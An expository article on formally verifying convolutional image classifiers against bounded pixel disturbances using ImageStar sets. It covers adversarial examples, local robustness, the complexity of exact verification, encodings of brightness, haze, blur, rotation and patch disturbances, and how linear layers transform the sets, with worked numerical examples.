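# Verifying convolutional image classifiers against bounded pixel disturbances with sets of images

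## Image classifiers, bounded disturbances and the verification question

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "bell pepper". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, whose numerical settings come from training on labelled pictures. Small changes to a picture's pixels can make such a network return a wrong label. Verifying a classifier means proving mathematically that no change within stated limits has this effect. Set-based verification attempts this proof by treating all the permitted images as one set and computing what the network can output on that set.

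The network takes an image as an array of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. A grey image has one channel and a colour image usually has three, for red, green and blue. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, are 28 × 28 × 1 arrays, or 784 numbers each. VGG16, a large classifier, takes colour images of about 150,000 numbers each.

The network is a chain of layers L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ, and each layer computes a new array from the one before it. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over the array. At each position, it outputs the weighted sum of the numbers under each grid plus a constant called the bias. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A pooling layer shrinks the array by replacing each small block with its average or its largest number. The last layers are usually fully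 connected, meaning each output is a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs plus a bias. The final layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier returns the class with the largest logit.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, chosen to maximise the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such inputs, called adversarial examples, as the product of small but intentionally worst-case perturbations. Random noise of the same size may well leave the classification unchanged, whereas an attacker searches for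 the combination of pixel changes that causes an error. Convolutional networks are also vulnerable, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats the case where the original and perturbed images look identical to the human eye.

An attack searches the permitted range of disturbances for an image that the network misclassifies. The usual method, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error, while staying within that range. Finding a misclassified image proves that the network can fail within the range, but finding none is only weak evidence that it can't, because the search tries only a handful of images. If each pixel of an MNIST digit may rise by one grey level, fall by one, or stay as it is, there are already 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, roughly 10³⁷⁴. Verification normally treats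 pixel values as real numbers, which makes the number of possible images infinite.

A network can contain errors that a good attack fails to find. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to misclassify certain images chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted error that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. These networks are artificial, so they do not show how often ordinary training leaves such errors behind, but they do show that a failed attack does not prove a network robust.

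Checking a fine grid of images also leaves the images between the grid points unverified. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected in *Reluplex* that the proofs of an earlier method of this kind hold only if the finite sample correctly represents everything between its points.

### Local robustness

Let I be the set of all images that the disturbance allows, let y be the correct class, and write fⱼ(x) for the logit that the network gives class j on image x. The network is locally robust on I if

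f_y(x) − fⱼ(x) > 0 for every image x in I and every class j ≠ y.

The difference on the left is the margin of the correct class over class j. In the most common benchmark, I contains every image whose pixels all lie within a distance ε of the corresponding pixels of an original image x₀. The definition also allows other sets, such as one in which only three pixels change.

Definitions in the literature differ on whether the label must be correct. Katz and colleagues require only that every image in the neighbourhood receive the same label as the original. A network that labels a panda image and every image in its neighbourhood as a gibbon therefore meets their definition but not the one above.

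A proof of local robustness for one handwritten 7 does not apply to another. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and no longer confines the search to a small region, and they could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Reachable sets and the three verdicts

The reachable set of the network is the set of all outputs it can produce from I, R = {f(x) : x in I}. One can build it layer by layer, by applying L₁ to every image in I, then L₂ to every array in the resulting set, and so on. If the correct class has the largest logit at every point of R, the network is robust on I. Otherwise, some image in I produces a point where it does not, and the network misclassifies that image or at best has a tie.

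Finding R exactly often takes too much computation, so a verifier may use an over-approximation, a set that contains R and possibly other points. Suppose the true margins on I run from 0.2 to 1.5, so the network is robust, but the over-approximation gives a range from −0.1 to 1.8. This range includes negative margins that no image in I produces, and nobody can tell from the range alone that they are spurious. A tighter over-approximation, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6 for example, would have proved robustness.

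A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A method based on over-approximation can be sound without being complete.

A verifier can return three verdicts: proved, violated or unknown. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a verification tool whose exact solver returns "safe" or "unsafe", the latter with a set of counterexamples. Its over-approximate solver returns "safe" or "unknown", and after an "unknown" the tool runs the network on sample inputs to look for a real violation. A complete method can also end in "unknown" if it runs out of time.

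In the annual competition for such tools, a correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it. This rule is sensible because anyone can check a violation by running the network on that image, whereas accepting a claimed proof means trusting the program.

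That trust has sometimes been misplaced. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every instance of one benchmark as proved, but this result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues then used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers. An implementation may therefore be unsound even when the method behind it is sound.

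### Linear programs

Much of the computation in set-based verification consists of solving linear programs. A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear inequalities. For example, suppose a classifier's margin is 3 − α₁ − 2α₂, where α₁ and α₂ each lie between −1 and 1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. These conditions define a five-sided region with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). A linear function on such a region always reaches its minimum at a corner, and the margins at these corners are 6, 4, 2, 1 and 2. The minimum is therefore 1, which proves that the margin is positive throughout the region. Without the condition α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, the region would include the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 0, and the proof would fail.

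Practical problems may have thousands of variables and too many corners to list. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, moves from corner to neighbouring corner while the value improves. Other algorithms solve any linear program in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### Why exact verification is hard

If a network had only convolutional, average pooling and fully connected layers, its margins would be linear functions of the pixels. For a set I described by linear inequalities, one LP per competing class would then decide robustness. ReLU layers can break this linearity. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input is negative for some images in I and positive for others, and the network then follows different linear formulas on different parts of I. Fixing the sign of every unstable neuron's input makes the problem linear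 again, so an LP can solve it, but n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Katz and colleagues worked with ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which would allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations if all were unstable.

A cleverer method probably couldn't avoid the enumeration in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all of them, and nobody has found one.

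Their argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The negation of x is then 1 − x, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂, q₃ becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

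which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the results for k clauses, and the sum is k exactly when all the clauses hold. All of this fits into a small ReLU network. A program that could quickly decide whether the network ever outputs k would thus quickly solve 3-SAT.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude these, requiring max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε for a very small ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets that requirement, so it excludes none of them. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, noted that the treatment of intermediate values was faulty and repaired the proof. One condition that works is max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½, which holds on the interval only at 0 and 1.

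Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that a solution can be checked quickly. The original proof used the input image as the solution to check, but didn't show that its numbers could be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on/off state of every ReLU, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs there are. Without that bound, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

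Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Deciding whether all images in the set are safe is the complementary problem, so *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes it as coNP-complete. This distinction makes no practical difference to the running time of a complete verifier.

The worst case need not be typical. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains how the Reluplex algorithm examines far fewer cases. It sets the ReLU conditions aside, works on the linear part, and often derives bounds that fix a neuron on one side of zero. The running time depends heavily on the size of the input set. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved robustness within a distance of 0.01 in 6 seconds, while a distance of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

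The difficulty also arises outside contrived formulas. Ladner and colleagues report results for 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers trained specifically to be provably robust. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, left 2,994 of these questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14 per cent of those about one network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites a hardness result by Soltanalian for networks with random noise on every weight and bias, which counts against the theoretical hope that hard instances might disappear under slight random changes to the weights.

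At an unstable neuron, a verifier can split the set in two and analyse both parts, which keeps the answer exact but may double the work each time. It can also keep one set and enlarge it to cover both cases, which keeps the work manageable but may give the result "unknown". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same trade-off for verifiers in general. Many tools combine the two approaches. NNV's entry in the 2026 competition first looked for counterexamples by simulation, then tried over-approximations, and used exact analysis, where possible, only if both failed.

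### From moving cars to images

The sets that NNV propagates come from a different field, the analysis of physical systems that change over time. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, wanted to know which states a linear system can reach from a whole set of starting states. One of their examples is a car on a straight road with a constant acceleration of 2, whose starting position and starting speed both lie between 2 and 4. Simulate it from the middle, position 3 and speed 3, and after two time units it is at position 13 with speed 7. Start it one unit further ahead and it ends one unit further ahead, at the same speed. Start it one unit faster and it ends two units further ahead and one unit faster. Because the system is linear, the effects of such changes simply add up, so every state that the car can reach at that moment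 has the form

(13, 7) + α₁(1, 0) + α₂(2, 1), with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1.

Three simulations therefore cover infinitely many starting states, and a system with n dimensions needs n + 1. Duggirala and Viswanathan called this kind of description a generalized star set. It describes states as a centre plus multiples of some direction vectors, with a condition on the multiples. As time passes, the centre and the directions change, but the condition stays the same.

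The weighted sums in a neural network are linear in the same sense, apart from the constant bias, which only shifts the centre. In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used this to carry star sets through fully connected ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. They gave an exact algorithm, which splits a star at each unstable neuron, and an over-approximate one, which keeps a single star per layer. On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact algorithm ran on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex using several processor cores, and the over-approximate one ran about 118 times faster on a single core.

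In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), Tran, Bak and colleagues then replaced the centre and the direction vectors with whole images, so that a convolutional layer can act on them directly. They applied the resulting sets, ImageStars, to VGG16 and the deeper VGG19, but only for very small input sets. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and nnenum, still use the method.

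## Encoding a pixel disturbance as a set of images

An ImageStar describes infinitely many images by means of one fixed image, a list of images that one may add to it in varying amounts, and limits on those amounts. Tran and colleagues write it as ⟨c, V, P⟩. The anchor image c is an array with a height, a width and a number of channels. V is a list of generator images v₁, …, vₘ, each the same size as c. P is a condition on m numbers α₁, …, αₘ, the predicate variables, which fix how much of each generator to add. The set consists of all images

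c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ such that Cα ≤ d.

Here α is the column of predicate variables, C is a matrix with one row per inequality, and d is the column of right-hand sides. If no α satisfies all the inequalities, the set is empty.

Take a grey image of 2 × 2 pixels with rows (0, 4) and (2, 3), and let the top-right pixel change by any amount from −2 to 2. This disturbance set needs one generator, which is 1 at the top-right pixel and 0 elsewhere:

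```
0  4         0  1
2  3   + α · 0  0      with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2
```

The limits on α are α ≤ 2 and −α ≤ 2, so C has entries 1 and −1, and both entries of d are 2. The top-right pixel ranges from 2 at α = −2 to 6 at α = 2, and the other three pixels do not change.

The same set can also be described with an anchor whose top-right pixel is 2 and α running from 0 to 4. The anchor is often the undisturbed image, but it doesn't have to be. It can even lie outside the set, since the inequalities may rule out α = 0.

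### Boxes, zonotopes and other shapes

A box lets each pixel vary independently within its own range. As an ImageStar, it has one generator for each pixel that can change, and each inequality limits a single predicate variable. A zonotope can have any generators, but each coefficient ranges independently over [−1, 1]. The one-pixel example is a box, and it can be written as a zonotope by changing the 1 in its generator to a 2 and letting the coefficient range over [−1, 1].

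Every zonotope is symmetric about its anchor, because reversing the sign of all the coefficients gives another member of the set. An ImageStar can be asymmetric. For example, suppose the top-right pixel rises by α₁ and the bottom-left pixel by α₂, where neither is negative and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 2. The possible pairs (α₁, α₂) form a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so no zonotope describes this set exactly.

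An ImageStar can represent any set of images defined by finitely many linear inequalities on the pixels. The anchor is the all-zero image and there is one generator per pixel, so the predicate variables are the pixel values, and C and d encode the inequalities. An ImageStar cannot exactly represent a set with curved surfaces. For example, if the disturbance limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), the set is a ball, and a verifier has to enclose it in a larger set with flat sides.

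ImageStars are also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. If two columns α and α′ both satisfy the constraint Cα ≤ d, so does every weighted average of them.

The definition also applies to arrays that aren't images. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the NNV tool, uses one template for vectors, images and videos. For a video, the anchor is the undisturbed clip and each generator is also a clip.

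### How many generators a disturbance needs

The number of generators depends on how many independent ways the pixels can change. A disturbance that alters every pixel may need only one generator.

| Disturbance | Generators |
|---|---|
| One pixel of a grey image | 1 |
| One pixel of a colour image, each channel independently | 3 |
| A 5 × 5 patch at a known place in a colour image | 75 |
| Every pixel of an MNIST digit within ε | 784 |
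| Every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image within ε | 150,528 |
| Uniform brightness, any image | 1 |
| Uniform brightness and contrast, any image | 2 |

For a patch, such as a sticker that can show anything, only the valid range of pixel values limits the predicate variables. For the ε disturbance, the limits are −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε. Even storing the set becomes a problem with 150,528 generators, each an image of 150,528 numbers.

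A uniform brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, so its single generator is 1 everywhere. A contrast change multiplies every pixel by 1 + α, which adds α times the original image, so the original image is both the anchor and the generator.

The generators encode how pixels change together, as well as the range of each pixel. If all four pixels of the example change independently by up to 2, the set is a four-dimensional box with 16 corners. If the brightness changes uniformly by up to 2, the set is a line segment between two opposite corners of that box. Each pixel has the same range in both cases, but the box also contains images in which one pixel brightens while its neighbour darkens, so a network that is robust on the segment may fail on the box.

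*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) handles changes of this kind by adding layers before the network to compute the disturbed image from a few parameters. The verifier then works on a set of parameter values. This approach certified ranges two to three orders of magnitude larger than those certified by converting the same changes into independent pixel ranges.

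Linear constraints can also link the changes to different pixels without reducing the number of generators. Requiring −1 ≤ α₁ − α₂ ≤ 1 for two neighbouring pixels means that their changes differ by at most 1, which excludes speckled noise. Another useful constraint limits the sum of the absolute values of all the changes to at most b. Writing this directly in terms of the αᵢ takes one inequality for every combination of signs, or 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities for an MNIST digit. An alternative is to give each pixel two generators, one that raises it and one that lowers it, and require the coefficients to be non-negative and sum to at most b. This takes only 1,568 generators and 1,569 inequalities.

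### Keeping pixels in their valid range

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after scaling, and a disturbance can push a pixel past either end. When each pixel has its own generator, the remedy is to tighten the limits. For an anchor pixel cᵢ and a disturbance of up to ε, they become

max(−ε, −cᵢ) ≤ αᵢ ≤ min(ε, 255 − cᵢ).

In the example image, the top-left pixel is already 0, so a disturbance of up to 2 can only raise it. Verification is still sound without restricting the set to valid pixel values, but a proof may then fail because the set includes images that no camera or file could produce.

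Clipping is harder when pixels share a generator. Suppose the brightness of the example image changes by α, between −2 and 2. Adding the inequality 0 + α ≥ 0 for the top-left pixel keeps that pixel valid, but it also rules out darkening the image at all. When a picture is actually darkened, it saturates, so the black pixel stays at 0 while the others get darker. The disturbed images therefore follow a path with a bend at α = 0. The darkest image has rows (0, 2) and (0, 1), and the brightest has rows (2, 6) and (4, 5). The image halfway between them has rows (1, 4) and (2, 3), which no uniform brightness change produces. The true set is therefore not convex, so no single ImageStar can represent it exactly.

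Two ImageStars encode the disturbance, one for darkening and one for brightening. Alternatively, one can keep the unclipped segment and add the clipping to the network with two extra ReLU neurons per pixel, since max(0, z) − max(0, z − 255) equals z clipped to the range from 0 to 255. The verifier handles these neurons like any others.

### The two input sets of the 2020 ImageStar paper

Tran and colleagues tested their MNIST classifiers on what they call a brightening attack, although this version darkens pixels. It picks out every pixel whose value x is at least a threshold d and lets it take any value x′ with

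0 ≤ x′ ≤ δx.

With d = 250 and δ = 0.01, a white pixel with value 255 ends up between 0 and 2.55. The ImageStar has one generator per attacked pixel. The attack affected 15 pixels on average at d = 250 and 25 at d = 240.

For any δ below 1, this set excludes the unmodified image. In the main comparison δ never exceeds 0.015, so each attacked pixel varies by less than four grey levels and is always almost black. An image in which a pixel fades from 255 to 200 is therefore also outside the set. A proof shows that the classifier still recognises a digit after its brightest pixels turn almost black, which is a severe change, but it doesn't establish local robustness around the original digit. Covering all the values between black and the original would require δ = 1, which makes each range at least 66 times as wide.

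The same paper uses an earlier form of the attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attack can raise any value of at least 1 − δ to any higher value up to 1. The resulting set of images does contain the unmodified image.

For the large networks VGG16 and VGG19, Tran and colleagues started from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that causes a misclassification. They ran it on 20 images of bell peppers. If x₀ is the original image and r is the change that DeepFool found, the input set is

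x₀ + (l + α)r, with 0 ≤ α ≤ δₘₐₓ.

The anchor is x₀ + l·r and the only generator is r, so the set is a line segment. In the main tests, l was 0.96, 0.97 or 0.98, which places the segment close to the successful attack, and δₘₐₓ was 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the attack turned a pixel from black to white, that pixel would vary by at most 0.00005 grey levels within the set. Practically all the images in the set would be identical if saved as ordinary picture files. These tests show that the method can process networks of this size, but they show little more about robustness than running the network once would.

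### Haze and blur

An ImageStar can exactly represent some realistic disturbances that change every pixel, because the disturbed image depends linearly on a few parameters. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze as x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the mist. The anchor is the original image x and the generator is C − x. For the example image and a mist of value 10, the generator has rows (10, 6) and (8, 7). No clipping is necessary, because every hazy image is a weighted average of x and C, which are both valid images.

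Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a grid of weights called a kernel. For a fixed image, the result is linear in the weights. Suppose the example image fades from sharp to completely uniform. Its average pixel value is 2.25, so the generator, which is the uniform image minus the sharp one, has rows (2.25, −1.75) and (0.25, −0.75), with α between 0 and 1.

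The kernel itself can also vary. Blurring with a 3 × 3 kernel adds up nine shifted copies of the image, each multiplied by its weight. A single ImageStar covers every such blur if its anchor is the all-zero image, its generators are these nine copies, and its constraints require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. This set also includes one-pixel shifts of the image, which result from kernels with all their weight on one off-centre entry. Further linear constraints, such as equal weights on opposite sides, would exclude those shifts. Exact verifiers that don't use ImageStars can handle such sets too. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that its verifier accepts convolutions of the original image if the disturbed images form a union of polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat sides.

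Blur is often described by a size or a spread instead, and the weights are usually not linear in either. If the size is a whole number, there are only finitely many blurred images, so it is enough to run the network on each one. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) takes this approach. A continuous spread σ is harder to handle. In the common Gaussian blur, the weights fall off as exp(−r²/2σ²) with distance r, so the blurred image follows a curve as σ changes.

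*veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a wildfire detector, faced this difficulty with a sensor whose blur depends on four numbers: two offsets, a spread and an intensity. The manufacturer's formula was too nonlinear for current verifiers, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate it, placed that network in front of the detector, and verified the two together over ranges of the four numbers. They judged the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but the proof strictly applies only to the imitation. Extending it to the manufacturer's formula would require a guaranteed bound on the error, which could be added as a small range around each pixel.

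### Rotation and camera motion

An ImageStar can't exactly represent the set of images produced by rotation. Rotating an image by an angle θ moves each point according to the sine and cosine of θ, and the new pixel values are interpolated from the old ones, so each pixel value follows its own curve as θ grows. A verifier therefore has to enclose these curves in a larger set, which also contains images that no rotation produces.

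The simplest enclosure is a box that bounds each pixel by its smallest and largest values over the range of angles. This box is far too big for a wide range of angles, so verifiers split the range and enclose each piece. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 pieces of 0.4 degrees each. The verifier proved 82.1 per cent of the pieces but only 15 per cent of the whole cases, because a case is proved only if all its pieces are.

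An ImageStar can enclose the curves more tightly than a box. One generator, shared by all the pixels, approximates each pixel's curve with a straight line as the angle changes, and another generator for each pixel covers the gap between the line and the curve. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) also replaces curves with straight pieces, and combines them with Lipschitz optimisation, which uses a limit on how fast a function can change to bound its values between sampled points.

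When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and uncover background that the original image doesn't show. The original image therefore doesn't determine the disturbance set, so the verifier also needs a model of the scene. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2023 workshop paper on verification against camera motion and work that certifies robustness by smoothing, which averages a model's answers over random disturbances.

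### A patch in an unknown place

All the disturbances so far act on known pixels. Suppose instead that either the top-right or the bottom-left pixel of the example image changes by up to 2, but never both. The set then contains the image with rows (0, 6) and (2, 3) and the image with rows (0, 4) and (4, 3). The image halfway between them has rows (0, 5) and (3, 3), so both of its pixels have changed and it is not in the set. Any convex set that contains the first two images also contains this one, so no single ImageStar can represent the set exactly.

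A union of ImageStars can encode disturbances that a single ImageStar cannot. The network is robust on the union exactly when it is robust on every member, so the only extra work is checking more sets. Standard tools allow for such unions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a property format that can join several boxes with "or".

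For patches, the number of sets is manageable. An n × n patch fits on an m × m image in (m − n + 1)² positions, which is 28² = 784 for a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) computes bounds for every position and takes the smallest margin. Chiang, Ni and colleagues consider this much computation tolerable when testing a finished network. Training would repeat it at every step, so there they use only a few positions, chosen at random or by a second network.

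As Chiang and colleagues point out, a proof for a square patch also covers any patch that fits inside the square. The same reasoning can reduce the number of positions that need a separate proof. An 8 × 8 region contains 16 positions of a 5 × 5 patch, so 49 such regions cover all 784 positions. However, each region needs 192 generators instead of 75 in a colour image, and its set includes many images that no 5 × 5 patch could produce, so more of the proofs are likely to fail.

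Keeping the positions separate can also give a stronger result. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) protects classifiers that assign several labels to one picture, and it records which labels a patch at each position could suppress. A single patch can't be in two places, so labels that are vulnerable only at different positions can't all be suppressed at once. PatchDEMUX is a defence built around a classifier, whereas verification checks the network without changing it.

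*Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing positions. It divides the image into fixed groups of pixels, and the attacker may change k of them, each by a Euclidean length of at most ε. An exact formulation has a yes-or-no variable for every group. The relaxation drops these variables and requires only that the lengths of the changes to all groups sum to at most kε. Every permitted attack satisfies this condition, so a proof remains valid. With k = 1, the worst-case score difference was on average only 0.34 per cent higher than with the yes-or-no variables.

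This method covers a narrower range of attacks than the word "patch" suggests. The groups don't overlap, so a patch that straddles a boundary counts as an attack on several groups. The changes are also faint. In the tests, each group had four pixels with values from 0 to 1, and ε was at most 0.3, while a sticker that turns four black pixels white makes a change of length 2. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only small fully connected networks, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

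### A few pixels anywhere

If the attacker may change any four pixels of an MNIST digit to any values, there are 784 × 783 × 782 × 781 / 24, or about 1.56 × 10¹⁰, possible sets of four pixels. Checking a thousand sets per second would take about six months. With five pixels, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² sets, and checking them at the same rate would take about 77 years.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) builds on Calzone, an earlier tool that reduces this number by checking larger sets. A network that is robust when 50 particular pixels change freely is also robust when any four of them change, so one check covers 230,300 choices of four pixels. Covering every choice of four pixels in the image takes at least 68,000 blocks of 50, and more in practice because blocks overlap. Each block defines a box, which is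 an ImageStar with 50 generators, though these tools pass the boxes to a verifier based on linear bounds.

A collection of blocks that contains every possible choice is called a covering design. A small example covers all 21 pairs of seven pixels with seven blocks of three:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Designs this efficient come from geometry and exist only for certain numbers of pixels. 784 isn't one of them, so Shapira and colleagues' tool, CoVerD, takes a design for a larger number and deletes the extra pixels. Deleting 5, 6 and 7 from the example leaves {1,2,4}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, which still cover every pair of the remaining four pixels. When the verifier can't prove robustness for a block, CoVerD splits it into smaller blocks. Once a block is down to the number of pixels the disturbance may change, CoVerD passes it to an exact solver, so the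 method is complete.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, derived the smallest convex set that contains every image with at most t changed pixels. It consists of all valid images whose pixel changes add up to at most t, where each change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For example, a pixel that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has a change of one half, because it could rise by at most 0.4. This set is an ImageStar with two generators per pixel, one that raises the pixel to its maximum and one that lowers it to its minimum. The coefficients are all between 0 and 1 and add up to at most t.

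A linear function has the same minimum over this larger set as over the images with at most t changed pixels, because the minimum occurs at a corner and every corner is such an image. The minimum is the function's value on the original image minus the t largest reductions that individual pixels can cause. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's example, a function of three pixels has the value 3.95 on the original image, and the pixels can lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The minimum is −12 if all three pixels may change and 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 if only two may.

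But a network with ReLU layers isn't linear, and the larger set contains many images that the attacker can't produce. Even for t = 1, it includes images in which all 784 pixels have changed, each by 1/784 of its allowed change. An exact analysis of this ImageStar could therefore find a misclassified image that exceeds the limit on changed pixels. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that their bound was usually too loose by itself, even for a single changed pixel, but it made CoVerD faster when they applied it within each block.

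*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) starts with broad groups of attacks and divides only those it can't prove safe. Each group is defined by a set S of pixels and a number l, and covers every attack that changes at most t − l pixels outside S. With S empty and l = 0, one group covers all attacks on up to t pixels. If the proof for that group fails, the method can fix one changed pixel, which gives 784 groups for an MNIST digit, and then fix a second pixel only in the groups that remain unproved. Alternatively, it can begin with large sets S and shrink them using covering designs. FocusBranch tests sample groups first, then picks the plan with the shortest predicted running time. With five changed pixels, it proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool.

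## How convolution, average pooling and other linear layers transform the set

Convolution, average pooling and fully connected layers turn one ImageStar into another without approximation. Each layer is affine, meaning it computes L(x) = Wx + b, where Wx is an array of weighted sums of the numbers in x, b is an array of biases, and the weights and biases are fixed. In average pooling, the weights are all equal and b is zero.

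Adding α times an image v to the input of such a layer adds α times Wv to its output. For an image in an ImageStar, this gives

L(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) = (Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + αₘWvₘ.

The right-hand side has the form of an ImageStar. Its anchor is Wc + b, the layer's output on the old anchor. Its generators are Wv₁, …, Wvₘ, the layer's outputs, without the bias, on the old generators. The constraints Cα ≤ d do not change. Tran and colleagues state this as a separate lemma for each type of layer, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives the version for stars made of vectors.

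The new set is exact if it contains every possible output and nothing else. Any image x in the input set has coefficients α with Cα ≤ d, and by the formula, L(x) is the member of the new ImageStar with the same coefficients, so no output is missing. Conversely, any member of the new ImageStar has coefficients that satisfy Cα ≤ d, so c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ is an image in the input set. The layer maps this image to that member, so the new set contains only possible outputs.

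This proof works even if the layer discards information. Average pooling gives many different images the same output, so different values of α may describe the same member of the new set, which is harmless. Inequalities on the pixels themselves would be harder to update. After a layer that merges pixels, the verifier would have to eliminate the old pixel values, and the number of inequalities can grow very quickly. An ImageStar avoids this because its inequalities constrain the coefficients, which the layer doesn't change.

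The bias b applies only to the anchor because a generator is a difference between two images. The layer adds the same b to both images, so it cancels: L(x + v) − L(x) = Wv. Adding b to every generator as well would wrongly add (α₁ + … + αₘ)b to the output, since the real bias doesn't depend on α. The code in *Adding New Set Types*, a guide from VeriVITAL, the group that develops NNV, stores the anchor and generators as columns of one array. It multiplies the whole array by W and adds b only to the first column, which holds the anchor.

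### Two filters and an average

In the example from the previous section, the image has rows (0, 4) and (2, 3), and its top-right pixel changes by α, with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The generator is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere. Filter 1 has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0) and bias −1. It fits on a 2 × 2 image in only one position, so it has one output:

```
anchor:      1·0 + 1·4 − 1·2 + 0·3 − 1 = 1
generator:   1·0 + 1·1 − 1·0 + 0·0     = 1
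output:      1 + α
```

The output ranges from −1 to 3. A program that mistakenly added the bias to the generator too would compute 1 − 1 = 0 for the generator, and the set would shrink to the single value 1. The program would be unsound, because it could then wrongly declare that the output is always positive.

Filter 2 has rows (0, 1) and (−2, 0) and bias 0. It gives 4 − 4 = 0 on the anchor and 1 on the generator, so its output is α. A layer with both filters produces an array with one position and two channels, (1 + α, α).

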